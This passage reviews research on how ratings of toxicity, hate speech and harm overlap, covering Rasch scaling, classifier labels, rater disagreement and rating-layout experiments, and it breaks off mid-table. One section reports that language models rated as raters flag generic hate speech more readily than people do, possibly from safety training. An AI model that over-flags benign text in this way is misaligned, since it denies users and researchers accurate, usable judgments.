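Toxicity labels overlap much more than broad harm categories do. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Anyone who rated a comment at least slightly toxic also chose one or more subtypes. The study used the median of the five ratings as the comment's severity:

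| Median rating | Identity attack | Insult | Threat | Profanity | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly toxic | 57% | 76% | 30% | 59% | 18% |
| Moderately toxic | 70% | 85% | 44% | 69% | 27% |
| Very toxic | 79% | 89% | 54% | 74% | 34% |
| Extremely toxic | 85% | 89% | 59% | 78% | 39% |
| All comments | 51% | 67% | 31% | 52% | 18% |

Identity attacks appear in 85% of extremely toxic comments and 57% of slightly toxic ones. (Kumar and colleagues describe the second group as slightly toxic "or lower", but this can't be right, because the figure for all comments is only 51%.) Every subtype becomes more common as severity rises. Summing each row gives an average of 2.4 subtypes per slightly toxic comment and 3.5 per extremely toxic one. This is what one would expect if a shared judgment of severity affected all the labels.

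But some of the increase may come from the procedure. Insults appear in 67% of all comments, even though the median rating for 53% of comments was "not at all toxic". A comment must therefore count as an insult even when only a minority of its raters marked it as one. Raters chose subtypes only if they found the comment toxic, so a comment that more raters find toxic has more chances to get each label. Suppose each rater who finds a comment toxic has a 15% chance of marking it as a threat, whatever its severity. The comment gets the threat label 39% of the time if three raters find it toxic and 56% if all five do.

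Asking about subtypes only after a toxic rating also creates correlations between the subtypes. Suppose a rater marks half of all comments as toxic, and each of two subtypes independently has a 50% chance of being applied to a toxic comment. The subtypes are uncorrelated among the toxic comments, but their correlation across all comments is 0.33 because the nontoxic ones have neither label.

Raters also disagreed widely about which subtypes applied. Among comments that all five raters found toxic, only 0.4% received the same set of subtypes from everyone. The typical group of five had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best group reached 0.57. Kumar and colleagues concluded that people agree more on how toxic a comment is than on why it is toxic. Low agreement normally shrinks the correlations between subtypes, so the pooled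 percentages could overstate or understate how much the underlying judgments overlap.

The study also deliberately included many comments that were likely to cause disagreement, so its percentages don't describe ordinary social media posts.

### Labels from a classifier

Dacon, Shomer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, present 9,930 Reddit comments with labels that look nested, with a broad category at the top and narrower ones within it:

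| Label | Comments |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | 7,529 |
| Identity attack | 4,494 |
| Insult | 2,244 |
| Obscene | 1,590 |
| Severe toxicity | 185 |
| Threat | 28 |

These labels came from Detoxify, a classifier that gives each comment a probability for each label, rather than from people. Dacon and colleagues counted a label as present when its probability was at least 0.5. Human annotators checked a random sample of 1,000 comments. They also considered the narrower labels only after deciding that a comment was toxic, so their procedure guaranteed that any comment with a narrower label was also labelled toxic.

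The counts alone establish only limited nesting among the classifier's labels. Toxicity and identity attack together have 12,023 labels for 9,930 comments, so at least 2,093 comments must have both. Toxicity and insult together have fewer than 9,930 labels, so the counts don't guarantee any overlap between them. Most comments with the narrower labels are probably also labelled toxic, but showing this requires the labels for individual comments.

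Dacon and colleagues also report strong correlations, using 0.7 as their threshold, among toxicity, insult and identity attack. These correlations must come from the classifier's probabilities, because the yes/no labels couldn't correlate that strongly. Given how common toxicity and insult are, their labels could correlate at no more than 0.31 even if every insult were toxic, and the limit for toxicity and identity attack is 0.51. Converting the probabilities to yes/no labels would make the same output look considerably less redundant.

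Because Detoxify learned from human labels, its output may partly reflect how people connect these harms. But a classifier can also base several probabilities on the same offensive word, so these results describe Detoxify better than they describe human judgment.

### Similar topics and similar judgments

Two harms can have clearly different topics and still receive scores that rise and fall together. The bribery example from PKU-SafeRLHF shows the difference between topic and judgment, since two responses on the same topic receive opposite judgments. One response explains how to pay the official and has three harm labels. Another warns that bribery is illegal, recommends a lawyer, and has no harm labels.

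Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, measured only the similarity of text. They used a language model to turn each prompt from five safety benchmarks, including BeaverTails, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then reduced these lists to points on a two-dimensional map and grouped nearby prompts. The five groups they named as most distinct concerned hate, self-harm, weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

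Bennion and colleagues chose six groups, partly because an existing taxonomy led them to expect more. One method for choosing the number peaked at six, and another suggested five. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when items are closer to their own group than to the next one, was about 0.47. The groups were therefore fairly distinct but not sharply separated, though the researchers had also chosen the settings that gave clear groups.

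The paper interprets its result as six distinct harm categories. All six groups lie on a two-dimensional map, so they aren't evidence of six independent dimensions. The method also assigns each prompt to exactly one group, so it can't represent a prompt that involves two harms. No person judged harm at any stage, and GPT-4 named the groups based on a few prompts from each.

Some of the separation may also come from differences between the benchmarks. The median prompt is over 700 characters long in two of them and between 55 and 136 in the other three. One of the long-prompt benchmarks concentrates on privacy and the other on self-harm. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may affect the results.

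The PKU-SafeRLHF team used a similar map to support their correlations, and found that categories with strongly negative correlations were also far apart on it. But their map plots prompts, which models had written separately for each category. It confirms that the prompts differ in topic, as expected, but doesn't show whether people judge the resulting harms separately.

### Toxicity, bias, deception and dangerous assistance together

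A direct test would have people score the same responses for toxicity, bias, deception and dangerous assistance. None of these datasets does this, although a suitable one may exist. DICES comes closest, with questions on harmful content, bias and misinformation, but none on deception. Its misinformation question covers false or outdated theories, which a chatbot can repeat without deliberately deceiving anyone.

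PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails both have categories for insults or hate speech, discrimination and several kinds of dangerous assistance. Both also cover some deception, PKU-SafeRLHF under "mental manipulation" and BeaverTails under "non-violent unethical behavior". But these labels can apply when a response helps a user deceive someone else, which is different from deceiving the user.

The BeaverTails guidelines exclude honesty from the rankings, except in special cases such as law, morality and personal safety. In one of their examples, a response to a question about the events of January 6 describes a presidential election in Ukraine. The guidelines note that the information is wrong but instruct annotators to mark the response as safe.

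## Psychometric scales for hateful text

PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails divide harm into categories. The Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley, collected ten ratings of each social media comment to combine them into one score. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) treats hatefulness as a scale that runs from supportive speech through neutral comments to calls for genocide.

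### Ten ratings for one score

The team wrote questions that they expected to fall at different points on this line. Raters judged a comment's sentiment, whether it attacked or defended a group, and whether it disrespected, insulted, humiliated or dehumanized the group. They also judged whether it described the group as inferior and whether it called for violence or genocide. The tenth question, whether the comment was hate speech, had three possible answers, and the others had five.

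The project covered about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so the team used classifiers to find more of the hateful and supportive ones. They recruited 11,143 people in the United States through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each person 26 comments. Six of these came from a shared reference set, which helped the team distinguish a rater who flags comments readily from one who happened to see especially hateful comments. The team aimed to get four raters for each of the other comments.

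Raters who saw no identity group in a comment skipped most of the questions, so the scale mainly describes comments about identity groups. The team later excluded 32% of the raters, leaving 7,619, because they had finished too quickly or their ratings fitted the statistical model badly.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A plain average of the ratings would count a point for disrespect the same as a point for genocide, and it would depend on which raters a comment happened to get. The many-facet Rasch model estimates these influences separately:

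log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = comment score − component difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty.

P_k is the probability that a rater gives a comment the rating k on one component, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next rating down. Higher ratings always mean more hateful. The four terms are:

- **Comment score:** how hateful the comment is.
- **Component difficulty:** how hateful a comment has to be before raters tend to report that component. It is −2.26 for disrespect and 3.11 for genocide.
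- **Rater severity:** how reluctant the rater is to choose the more hateful answers. This is a different use of the word from the severity of a harm, and a "severe" rater flags fewer comments.
- **Step difficulty:** how hard it is to move from one answer to the next, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree".

One reference comment, which called members of an ethnic group human cockroaches, scored 1.51. The dehumanization question has a difficulty of 0.61. If it allows only yes or no, so that the step difficulty is 0, and the rater's severity is also 0, the log-odds of a yes are 1.51 − 0.61 = 0.90, or a 71% chance. The chance of a yes on the genocide question is 17%. For a rater with a severity of 1, the two chances fall to 48% and 7%.

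Step difficulties matter when a question has more than two answers. Suppose a question has three answers with step difficulties of −1 and 1, and the comment's score equals the component difficulty plus the rater's severity. The middle answer then has a probability of 58%, and the other two have 21% each.

The model assumes one dimension because each comment has only one score, which applies to all ten components. A more hateful comment must have a higher chance of a hateful rating on every component, and the components must keep the same order of difficulty for every comment. A politely worded argument for genocide would violate the assumption of one dimension, because raters might report a call for genocide but no insult. The model also assumes that every component separates more hateful comments from less hateful ones equally sharply, whereas a two-parameter model estimates how sharply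 each component separates them.

Under these assumptions, the total of the ratings is sufficient for estimating a comment's score. If a rater gives two comments the same total, the model gives them the same score, even if one got its points mostly for insults and the other for threats.

### How well one dimension fits

Kennedy and colleagues checked each component with two statistics, infit and outfit. Both compare how much the ratings differ from the model's predictions with how much they should differ by chance. A value of 1 is ideal, a higher value means the ratings are more erratic than expected, and a lower value means they are more predictable. Outfit is more sensitive than infit to isolated ratings that are far from the prediction.

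| Component | Difficulty | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Disrespect | −2.26 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Attack or defend | −1.10 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Inferior status | −0.51 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| Dehumanization | 0.61 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Violence | 2.22 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
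| Genocide | 3.11 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

All the values fall within the team's target range of 0.7 to 1.3, and the order of difficulty is roughly what they expected. The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94. These results are good, although removing raters who fitted the model badly must have helped.

The team kept all ten components but merged answers that raters did not use consistently. According to *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), sentiment and disrespect kept five answers, insult and attack-or-defend went down to four, humiliation went down to three, and the other five components became yes/no questions. Agreement between raters rose on every component after these changes. The 2020 analysis may have merged fewer answers, since it mentions 33 possible totals and this scheme allows only 22.

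Good fit statistics don't rule out a second dimension. Linacre's *Detecting Multidimensionality* points out that the Rasch model produces a one-dimensional measure however many dimensions the data have. The recommended check, which Kennedy and colleagues don't report, is to look for patterns in the residuals. These are the differences between the ratings people gave and the ones the model predicts. If one dimension explains the ratings, the residuals are random noise. But if the same comments get higher ratings than predicted for both violence and genocide, those residuals correlate and produce a large eigenvalue. Winsteps' *Dimensionality investigation*, a help page for Rasch software, treats an eigenvalue above 2 as larger than chance would produce.

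The correlations between components give some reason to expect a second dimension. Kennedy and colleagues used polychoric correlations, which extend the tetrachoric correlation to questions with more than two answers. These range from 0.31 to 0.93, which implies between about 1.2 and 4.6 effective dimensions. The two strongest are 0.93, between violence and genocide, and 0.89, between insult and disrespect.

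If a single factor produced all the correlations, the correlation between any two components would equal the product of their correlations with that factor. Because no correlation can exceed 1, violence and genocide would each have to correlate with the factor at 0.93 or more, and insult and disrespect at 0.89 or more. Violence and insult would then correlate with each other at 0.83 or more.

Sachdeva and colleagues found that violence and genocide correlated only weakly with the other components, which they see as natural for components far apart on one spectrum. They used rank correlations of average ratings, which rarity can lower much as it lowers correlations between yes/no labels. The result therefore doesn't settle the question, but it is a decent hint that violence forms a partly separate dimension.

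Different kinds of hate can also get nearly the same score on the single scale. Reference comments for hostility and dehumanization had similar average scores, as did those for violence and genocide. Kennedy and colleagues considered merging each pair of levels. Whether merging them makes sense depends on the scale's purpose. The Winsteps page gives the example of an arithmetic test, which can have one dimension for school administrators and several for a psychologist diagnosing learning difficulties.

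### A scale with five factors

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, set out to build a scale with several dimensions. They collected 98 definitions of hate speech and interviewed seven researchers who had studied or experienced it. Ten hate speech researchers then sorted the resulting themes into eight facets: speaker, target, content, context, impact, intention, language style and miscellaneous cues. These facets show how experts organize the concept, but not whether ratings of them would vary independently.

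The next step was a set of 39 statements covering only content, target and impact. In two rounds, 170 people rated one hateful post and one neutral post on these statements. Parallel analysis supported either four or five factors, and Sang and Stanton chose five:

- encouraging or threatening violence
- showing fear of, or dislike for, groups such as women or foreigners
- a mixture of harmful impact, insults to human dignity and slander
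- groundless accusation
- moral violation, such as intolerance or lack of respect

Sang and Stanton then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies which statements belong to which factor and tests how well that structure fits the data. The final model kept all five factors but only 13 of the 39 statements. It fitted well, with a comparative fit index of 0.991, where 1 is best, and a root mean square error of approximation of 0.042, where 0 is best. But they had repeatedly removed statements to improve the fit, so the model needs testing on new ratings.

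Three of the correlations between factors were above 0.75. Sang and Stanton acknowledge that this would normally raise doubts about whether the factors are distinct, but they think it is too early to merge any after testing only two posts.

A more basic problem is that the study used only two posts, one hateful and one neutral. The difference between them can account for only one dimension, because two points always lie on a line. The other factors must therefore come from differences between raters, such as some seeing more violence in the hateful post and others seeing more unfair accusation. The study is evidence that people differ in several ways when they judge a hateful post, but it can't show how many ways hateful posts differ from each other. Some of the statements also worked differently across age and personality groups, although only 27 of the 170 raters were older than 33.

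The five factors therefore don't contradict the Berkeley scale. The Berkeley analysis compares comments, and its model reduces the differences between raters to a single severity score for each rater. Violence is somewhat distinct in both studies, so it is the best candidate for a second dimension of hateful text.

### Language models on the human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the ten Berkeley questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. They kept the comment scores and component difficulties from the human ratings and estimated a severity for each model. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they rated comments as hateful more readily.

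They then added a term to the statistical model for each combination of language model and component. The term measures whether a language model flags that component more or less readily than the language model's overall severity predicts. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant. All nine language models flagged the direct hate speech question more readily than expected, while most flagged dehumanization, violence and genocide less readily.

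Two comments illustrate the difference. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people but only two of the nine models labeled it dehumanizing. The other was about violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models labeled it a call for violence, but 75% of people and only one model labeled it a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the questions about extreme harms more literally, but apply the general hate speech label whenever negative language appears near a mention of an identity group. They suspect that safety training causes this broad labeling, but they didn't test this.

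The models flagged some of the ten components more readily than others, which suggests that the components are not interchangeable measures of one thing. Each question also seems to have a meaning of its own, which people and models can interpret differently. A single score can hide these differences. Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the models' ratings of 5,990 comments, and its ranking of the comments correlated with the human ranking at 0.916, even though violence and genocide were much further apart in difficulty on the models' scale than on the human one.

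The models also used the five answers inconsistently. For dehumanization, violence and genocide, the step difficulties had no clear order, as can happen when raters rarely use the middle answers. The models still agreed with each other fairly well about violence, so checking agreement alone would have missed the problem.

Reversing the order of the questions, so that the one about genocide came first, made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose hateful answers. These four were the least capable of the nine. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing an answer over the next less hateful one fell by nearly half. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag text less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between capability and severity (reluctance to flag).

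### Why hate fits one scale better than crime, drugs and privacy

Ratings of hate can fit one scale because the components are roughly cumulative. A comment that calls for killing members of a group nearly always disrespects them too, but most disrespectful comments don't call for killing. Suppose four yes/no components were perfectly cumulative. A comment with two yeses would then have the two most common components, so you could work out which components it has from the total alone. If the components weren't cumulative, any of six pairs could produce that total.

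Crime, drugs and privacy don't form an ordered scale of this kind. Instructions for making methamphetamine are not a more extreme version of publishing someone's address, and a response can contain one without the other. A Rasch program would still produce a score from these labels, but the "difficulty" of each category would mostly reflect how rare it was in the dataset.

The design of the Berkeley project also favored a single dimension. The team chose components that they expected to lie on one line, and each rater answered all the questions about a comment, so the rater's overall impression could influence every answer (a halo effect). The team also sampled extra comments from both ends of the scale, which raises the correlations between components. Suppose two components each get half their variance from overall hatefulness and half from unrelated sources, so that they correlate at 0.5.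 If the sampling triples the variance in hatefulness, the correlation rises to 0.75.

The category-by-category prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF increased its effective number of dimensions, which was roughly 15 to 17 out of 19, compared with at most 4.6 out of 10 for the Berkeley components. Some of that gap comes from sampling and from different correlation coefficients. But even with better sampling, drug recipes and leaked addresses wouldn't be different levels of a single scale.

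## Surveys in which many people judge the same material

Most comments in the Berkeley hate speech project had ratings from only about four people. That is enough to score a comment, but not to find out whether people react to different things in it. For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had all 100 raters score every request from 0 to 100. Their results show a good deal about what makes people call a request harmful, but much less about how many separate harms people perceive.

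### What predicts a harm rating

Li and colleagues wanted many borderline requests, because these produce the most disagreement. They took 5,692 existing test prompts and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. For illegal gun sales, for example, the mildest version asks about the legal steps for buying a firearm, and a middle version asks whether private sales are really untraceable. An algorithm then picked 150 of the 62,612 results, with nearly two-thirds of the 150 coming from the middle three levels.

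Raters had to imagine that the AI answered each request helpfully and accurately. Their average ratings correlated at 0.59 with DeepSeek's target harm levels.

The researchers used two other models to describe the content of each request. SafetyAnalyst scored 16 kinds of harmful action, such as criminal activity, and seven kinds of harmful effect, such as physical harm. Kaleido listed the values, rights and duties at stake, which the researchers grouped into 39 categories. The researchers then predicted the ratings from these features using lasso regression, which drops features that add little. They kept every variance inflation factor below 5 to limit the overlap between features. The final model had 42 features and explained 27% of the variance in the ratings.

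Child harm, self-harm and criminal activity were among the features that raised ratings. Psychological harm, social harm, and cultural diversity and inclusion had negative weights. Li and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers than to psychological or institutional ones.

These statistics need some caution because the 15,000 ratings cover only 150 requests. Even 42 features made of random numbers would be expected to explain about 28% of the variance in the requests' average ratings. The 27% refers to individual ratings, which are harder to predict, so chance probably explains some of it but can't explain all of it. The regression also gave each rater a separate baseline but not each request, so it treated 100 ratings of one request as 100 independent pieces of evidence about that request's features. Li and colleagues report that 36 of the 42 features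 were statistically significant, which is probably too many.

### Why 42 predictors are not 42 dimensions

Even if all 42 features affect the ratings, people may not perceive 42 separate harms, or even two. They might have a single sense of how bad a request's consequences would be. Child harm, crime and self-harm would each make the consequences seem worse, and the regression would give each one its own weight. But people might instead judge each harm separately and add up the results, which could produce exactly the same ratings and the same regression. Separate scores for each harm would distinguish these two cases, but the raters gave only an overall rating.

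The low variance inflation factors describe the overlap between features that AI models extracted, so they don't show how many independent dimensions human judgments contain. A person might see no difference between two harms that SafetyAnalyst scores quite differently.

The number 42 also depends on the method, since lasso tends to keep only one of two nearly interchangeable features. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the features with statistical summaries of the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as it processed each request. The regression explained 34% of the variance with 42 of these summaries and 39% with 70, but using 70 summaries is not evidence that there are 70 kinds of harm.

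### The negative weight on psychological harm

A regression weight measures how ratings differ when one feature changes and all the others stay the same. The negative weight for psychological harm therefore doesn't show that people think such harm makes a request safer, or that requests involving it got low ratings.

Suppose ratings follow this rule, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

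rating = 20 + 50 × crime − 10 × psychological harm.

Suppose also that 80% of the requests involving psychological harm involve crime, compared with 20% of the other requests. The average rating is then 50 for requests with psychological harm and 30 for requests without it. An analyst who left crime out of the regression would get a weight of +20 for psychological harm instead of −10.

The real weight could be negative for a similar reason. SafetyAnalyst may emphasize psychological harm mainly when a request poses no physical danger, so the weight would partly reflect the absence of that more serious danger. The simple correlation between psychological harm and the ratings would better indicate whether people consider such requests harmful.

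### Differences between raters

Even if each person gives only one score per request, a set of ratings can have several dimensions because raters differ in what they are strict about. If some people are strict about drugs and lenient about insults, while others are the reverse, then strictness has at least two dimensions.

Li and colleagues recorded ten demographic characteristics of each rater and 21 psychological measures, covering values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. Parallel analysis reduced the 21 measures to three factors. The first contrasts power and authority with concern for other people's welfare, the second combines kindness with openness to ideas, and the third contrasts tradition with pleasure and excitement. These factors, which the researchers call weakly interpretable, describe the raters' values and personalities rather than dimensions of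 harm.

The raters' traits alone explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the regression included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. The percentages are low partly because the researchers chose requests that varied widely in harm, so most of the variation was between requests. People may also differ in ways the questionnaires didn't measure.

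Some traits were associated with stronger or weaker reactions to particular harms, as one would expect if strictness had several dimensions, but every such effect was smaller than 0.04 standard deviations. For example, raters who scored higher on the authority factor reacted more to sexual content and less to child harm. With 13 traits and about 60 features, there are roughly 800 possible combinations, so a few would look significant by chance.

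A more direct test would correlate raters' average scores for different types of request. If strictness about sexual content and strictness about crime correlated at 0.9 across raters, the two would amount to 1.1 effective dimensions, compared with 1.8 if they correlated at 0.3. Li and colleagues don't report this analysis, though their data would allow it.

GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points after seeing 100 of that person's other ratings, compared with about 25 points after seeing 100 group averages. This shows that raters differ consistently, but the model may have learned only that some people give high ratings to everything, which would be a single dimension.

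Annotators can also disagree for reasons unrelated to their views on harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes annotators who misunderstand the task, annotators who interpret ambiguous instructions differently, and annotators who hold different values. Any of these differences can produce a factor. If half the annotators judge the user's request and the other half judge the AI's response, a factor analysis across annotators could find a dimension that separates the two groups.

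Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each annotator's safe/unsafe labels to see what that annotator reacts to. A list of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, describes the content of each text, and the model predicts "safe" unless the concepts present weigh toward "unsafe". This lets researchers compare annotators concept by concept. The models predicted more than 80% of labels correctly when the annotators were themselves language models. In the human ratings from DICES, they showed systematic differences in safety priorities between demographic groups. The method can't detect reactions to anything missing from the list, which a language model supplied.

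### What people write in their own words

Free-text comments can reveal considerations that a fixed list leaves out. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) showed 637 people about 50 AI-generated images each, from a set of 1,000, along with the prompts used to generate them. Participants rated how harmful or offensive each image was to them and would be to other people. They then chose reasons from a list: violence, sexual content, stereotypes or hate, or some other harm. They could also answer that the image was not harmful or that they didn't understand it.

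Participants wrote 5,372 optional comments. A third of the participants wrote none, and 90 people, or 14% of participants, wrote more than 20 each. Those 90 people must have written at least 35% of the comments.

Many comments went beyond the listed reasons. Wang and colleagues counted 233 mentions of fear. Nearly half of these were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images the participant had marked as not harmful. Image quality also affected judgments, although the instructions didn't mention it. One person dismissed a distorted face as a harmless flaw, while another took a distorted face in a different image as a sign of pain. Some participants also judged the prompt, despite instructions to focus on the image. One wrote that the image was harmless but the prompt definitely wasn't.

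Wang and colleagues also noticed that nudity tended to outweigh stereotypes and violence in people's comments. If participants stop looking for other harms once they notice nudity, the labels will overlap less than the harms do. To reduce this problem, the researchers suggest asking participants for a primary and a secondary reason.

On average, 79% of participants rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves, and 11% did the opposite. The average gap on the scale from 0 to 4 was 0.34 points for white participants and 0.14 for Black participants. Part of the gap may come from the wording, which asked how harmful "any other people" would find the image, because it's easy to imagine that somebody would be offended.

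Whether harm to oneself and harm to others are separate dimensions depends on how the two scores correlate, not on the gap between their averages. If everyone rated every image exactly 0.3 points higher for others, the scores would correlate perfectly and the effective number of dimensions would be 1. Wang and colleagues report only the averages and the level of agreement between participants, not the correlation between the two scores.

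They also had GPT-4o look for moral language, which it found in 24% of the comments and 7% of the prompts. Comments about care, equality or purity tended to accompany higher harm ratings. The result for purity is weak evidence, though, because only 31% of the classifier's purity labels were correct when Wang and colleagues tested it on Reddit posts that people had already labelled.

The comments are good evidence that lists of harm categories omit factors that affect people's ratings, but they don't show whether these factors vary independently. For example, image distortion could be a dimension of its own, or it could just make violent images seem worse. Wang and colleagues recommend having annotators rate distortion separately, which would help answer this.

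### Are harm, fairness and purity separate?

Psychologists have long debated whether moral judgments have several distinct sources. Moral Foundations Theory proposes five innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity covers things like sexual taboos, contamination and sacrilege. The rival Theory of Dyadic Morality holds that all moral judgments, including those about purity, rest on perceptions of harm.

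In *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) had 2,716 people rate 2,941 photographs on how much they brought to mind each of the five concerns. The average ratings for every pair of concerns correlated above 0.5 across the photographs, so the effective number of dimensions is below 2.5 out of 5. Few photographs strongly evoked only one concern, but for each concern the researchers found at least 67 morally good or bad photographs that evoked it more than the other four.

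The selection of photographs probably raised these correlations. The scales measured how relevant each concern was to a photograph, so acts of kindness and cruelty could both score high on care, while a photograph with no moral content scored low on all five concerns. Including many photographs with moral content and many without it makes ratings of the five concerns correlate, even if people distinguish the concerns well within morally charged scenes.

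Crone and colleagues also warn against assuming that the averages describe individual people. Average ratings of care and fairness correlated at 0.58 across photographs, but when the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each person, it averaged 0.32 and was negative for 11% of people. Much of this drop could come from random error, since one person's rating is far less reliable than an average of about 35 ratings. Neither number should be treated as the true overlap between care and fairness.

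*Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* (Chakroff, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports an experiment that provides evidence for separate domains. The researchers analyzed ratings from 331 people, who each read four short descriptions of the same type of act. The acts were either harmful, such as punching someone in the ribs, or impure, such as exposing someone to bodily fluids, and the actor did them either to someone else or to himself. The researchers averaged ratings of damage and anger into a harm score, and ratings of unnaturalness and disgust into an impurity score.

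On a seven-point scale, impure acts averaged 5.1 for impurity and 4.3 for harm, while harmful acts averaged 4.2 and 4.4. The target mattered too. People rated acts against oneself as more impure than harmful, whereas acts against others got similar scores for both. Once the researchers removed the variation that the two scores shared, harming oneself counted as more impure than harmful, and defiling someone else as more harmful than impure. ("Oneself" here means the person committing the act, not the viewer, as it did in the image study.)

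Political differences also depended on the act's target. More conservative participants judged acts against oneself especially harshly, but the experiment found no such pattern for impure acts compared with harmful ones. Differences between raters can therefore reveal a distinction that the names of the categories don't capture.

The experiment supports some separation between harm and impurity, but the two scores correlated at 0.76, which gives 1.3 effective dimensions. Ratings within each score were hardly more alike than ratings from different scores. Unnaturalness and disgust correlated at 0.73, and damage and anger at 0.66. Ratings from different pairs correlated at about 0.64 on average, assuming all four ratings had equal variance.

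Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) object in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* that purity is not a single concept. They reviewed 158 articles that defined it and found about nine meanings, including avoiding disease, respecting God, self-control and keeping to the natural order. The average definition combined three or four of these, and about three-quarters of the definitions contrasted purity with harm.

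Gray and colleagues also describe a study in which Americans rated how similar pairs of moral violations were. Pairs of purity violations had an average similarity of 2.27, compared with 2.76 for pairs of harm violations and 2.89 for pairs of loyalty violations. In another study, people rated how harmful and how impure standard examples of harm and purity violations were. The two ratings correlated at 0.89 after correction for random error, and people rated the harm violations as more impure than the purity violations.

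The low similarity between purity violations suggests splitting purity into several categories, while the high correlation between impurity and harm ratings suggests merging purity with harm. The two findings are compatible because similarity ratings mostly reflect what the acts are about, and people may use "impure" as another word for "wrong". Eating rotten meat and selling one's soul have little in common, but someone who strongly disapproves of either may give it high scores for both harm and impurity.

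Gray and colleagues have a stake in the dispute because they favor the harm-based theory, but Chakroff and colleagues, who argue for separate domains, found nearly as strong a correlation. Most plausibly, one broad judgment of wrongness accounts for most of the variation in ratings of harm and impurity, with a smaller distinction between them. For AI ratings, this suggests that scores for "harmful" and "offensive", which both express disapproval, will correlate more with each other than factual labels such as "contains nudity" and "names a private person" do.

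### Risk and benefit

Surveys about technology raise a similar problem with helpfulness. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. They rated each scenario for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

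The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. This fits earlier research on other technologies, which Brauner and colleagues say consistently finds that people tend to see useful technologies as safe and risky ones as less beneficial. Among technologies in use, one might expect people to rate the riskier ones as more beneficial, since they have little reason to keep one that is both dangerous and useless. A general attitude could explain the pattern, because someone who likes a technology may rate its benefits high and its risks low without considering them separately.

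The correlation between risk and benefit ratings can depend on whether it is computed across people or across scenarios. If enthusiasts rate benefits high and risks low in every scenario, while skeptics do the reverse, the two ratings correlate negatively across people. They could still correlate positively across scenarios if both groups agree that the most powerful uses of AI are the most useful and the most dangerous. The survey design allows both analyses.

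The same effect could distort ratings of AI responses. When a user asks for help reading a former partner's email, complete instructions are both more helpful and more harmful than a vague hint, so helpfulness and harm should correlate positively among such answers. But a rater who disapproves of the complete instructions might also mark them as unhelpful, which could make the correlation negative.

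The effective number of dimensions wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it is the same for correlations of 0.5 and −0.5. The sign matters to a developer because a positive correlation means that making the model more helpful on these requests also makes it more harmful, while a negative one suggests that the developer can make it more helpful and less harmful at once.

PluriHarms avoids the problem by telling raters to assume a helpful answer, but its ratings therefore can't show how helpfulness and harm are related. PKU-SafeRLHF asks about helpfulness and harm separately, so annotators can say that a dangerous answer is helpful, though a general feeling of approval can still influence both ratings. Defining helpfulness clearly, for example as how well the answer achieves what the user asked for, whether or not the annotator approves, might reduce that influence.

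## Experiments on raters and on the layout of the rating task

If a general feeling of approval or disgust affects several ratings at once, changing how people give those ratings should change how strongly the ratings correlate. Researchers can test this by having randomly assigned groups rate the same texts under different procedures. Because the texts are identical, any reliable difference between the groups comes from the procedure. But many studies of rating procedures report only how often people use each label or how well raters agree, and either can change while the correlations between labels stay the same.

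### Five ways to ask about the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five task layouts and up to 50 tweets, and collected three sets of labels per tweet in each layout. Everyone saw the same kind of tutorial, which included tweets that deserved both labels.

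| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
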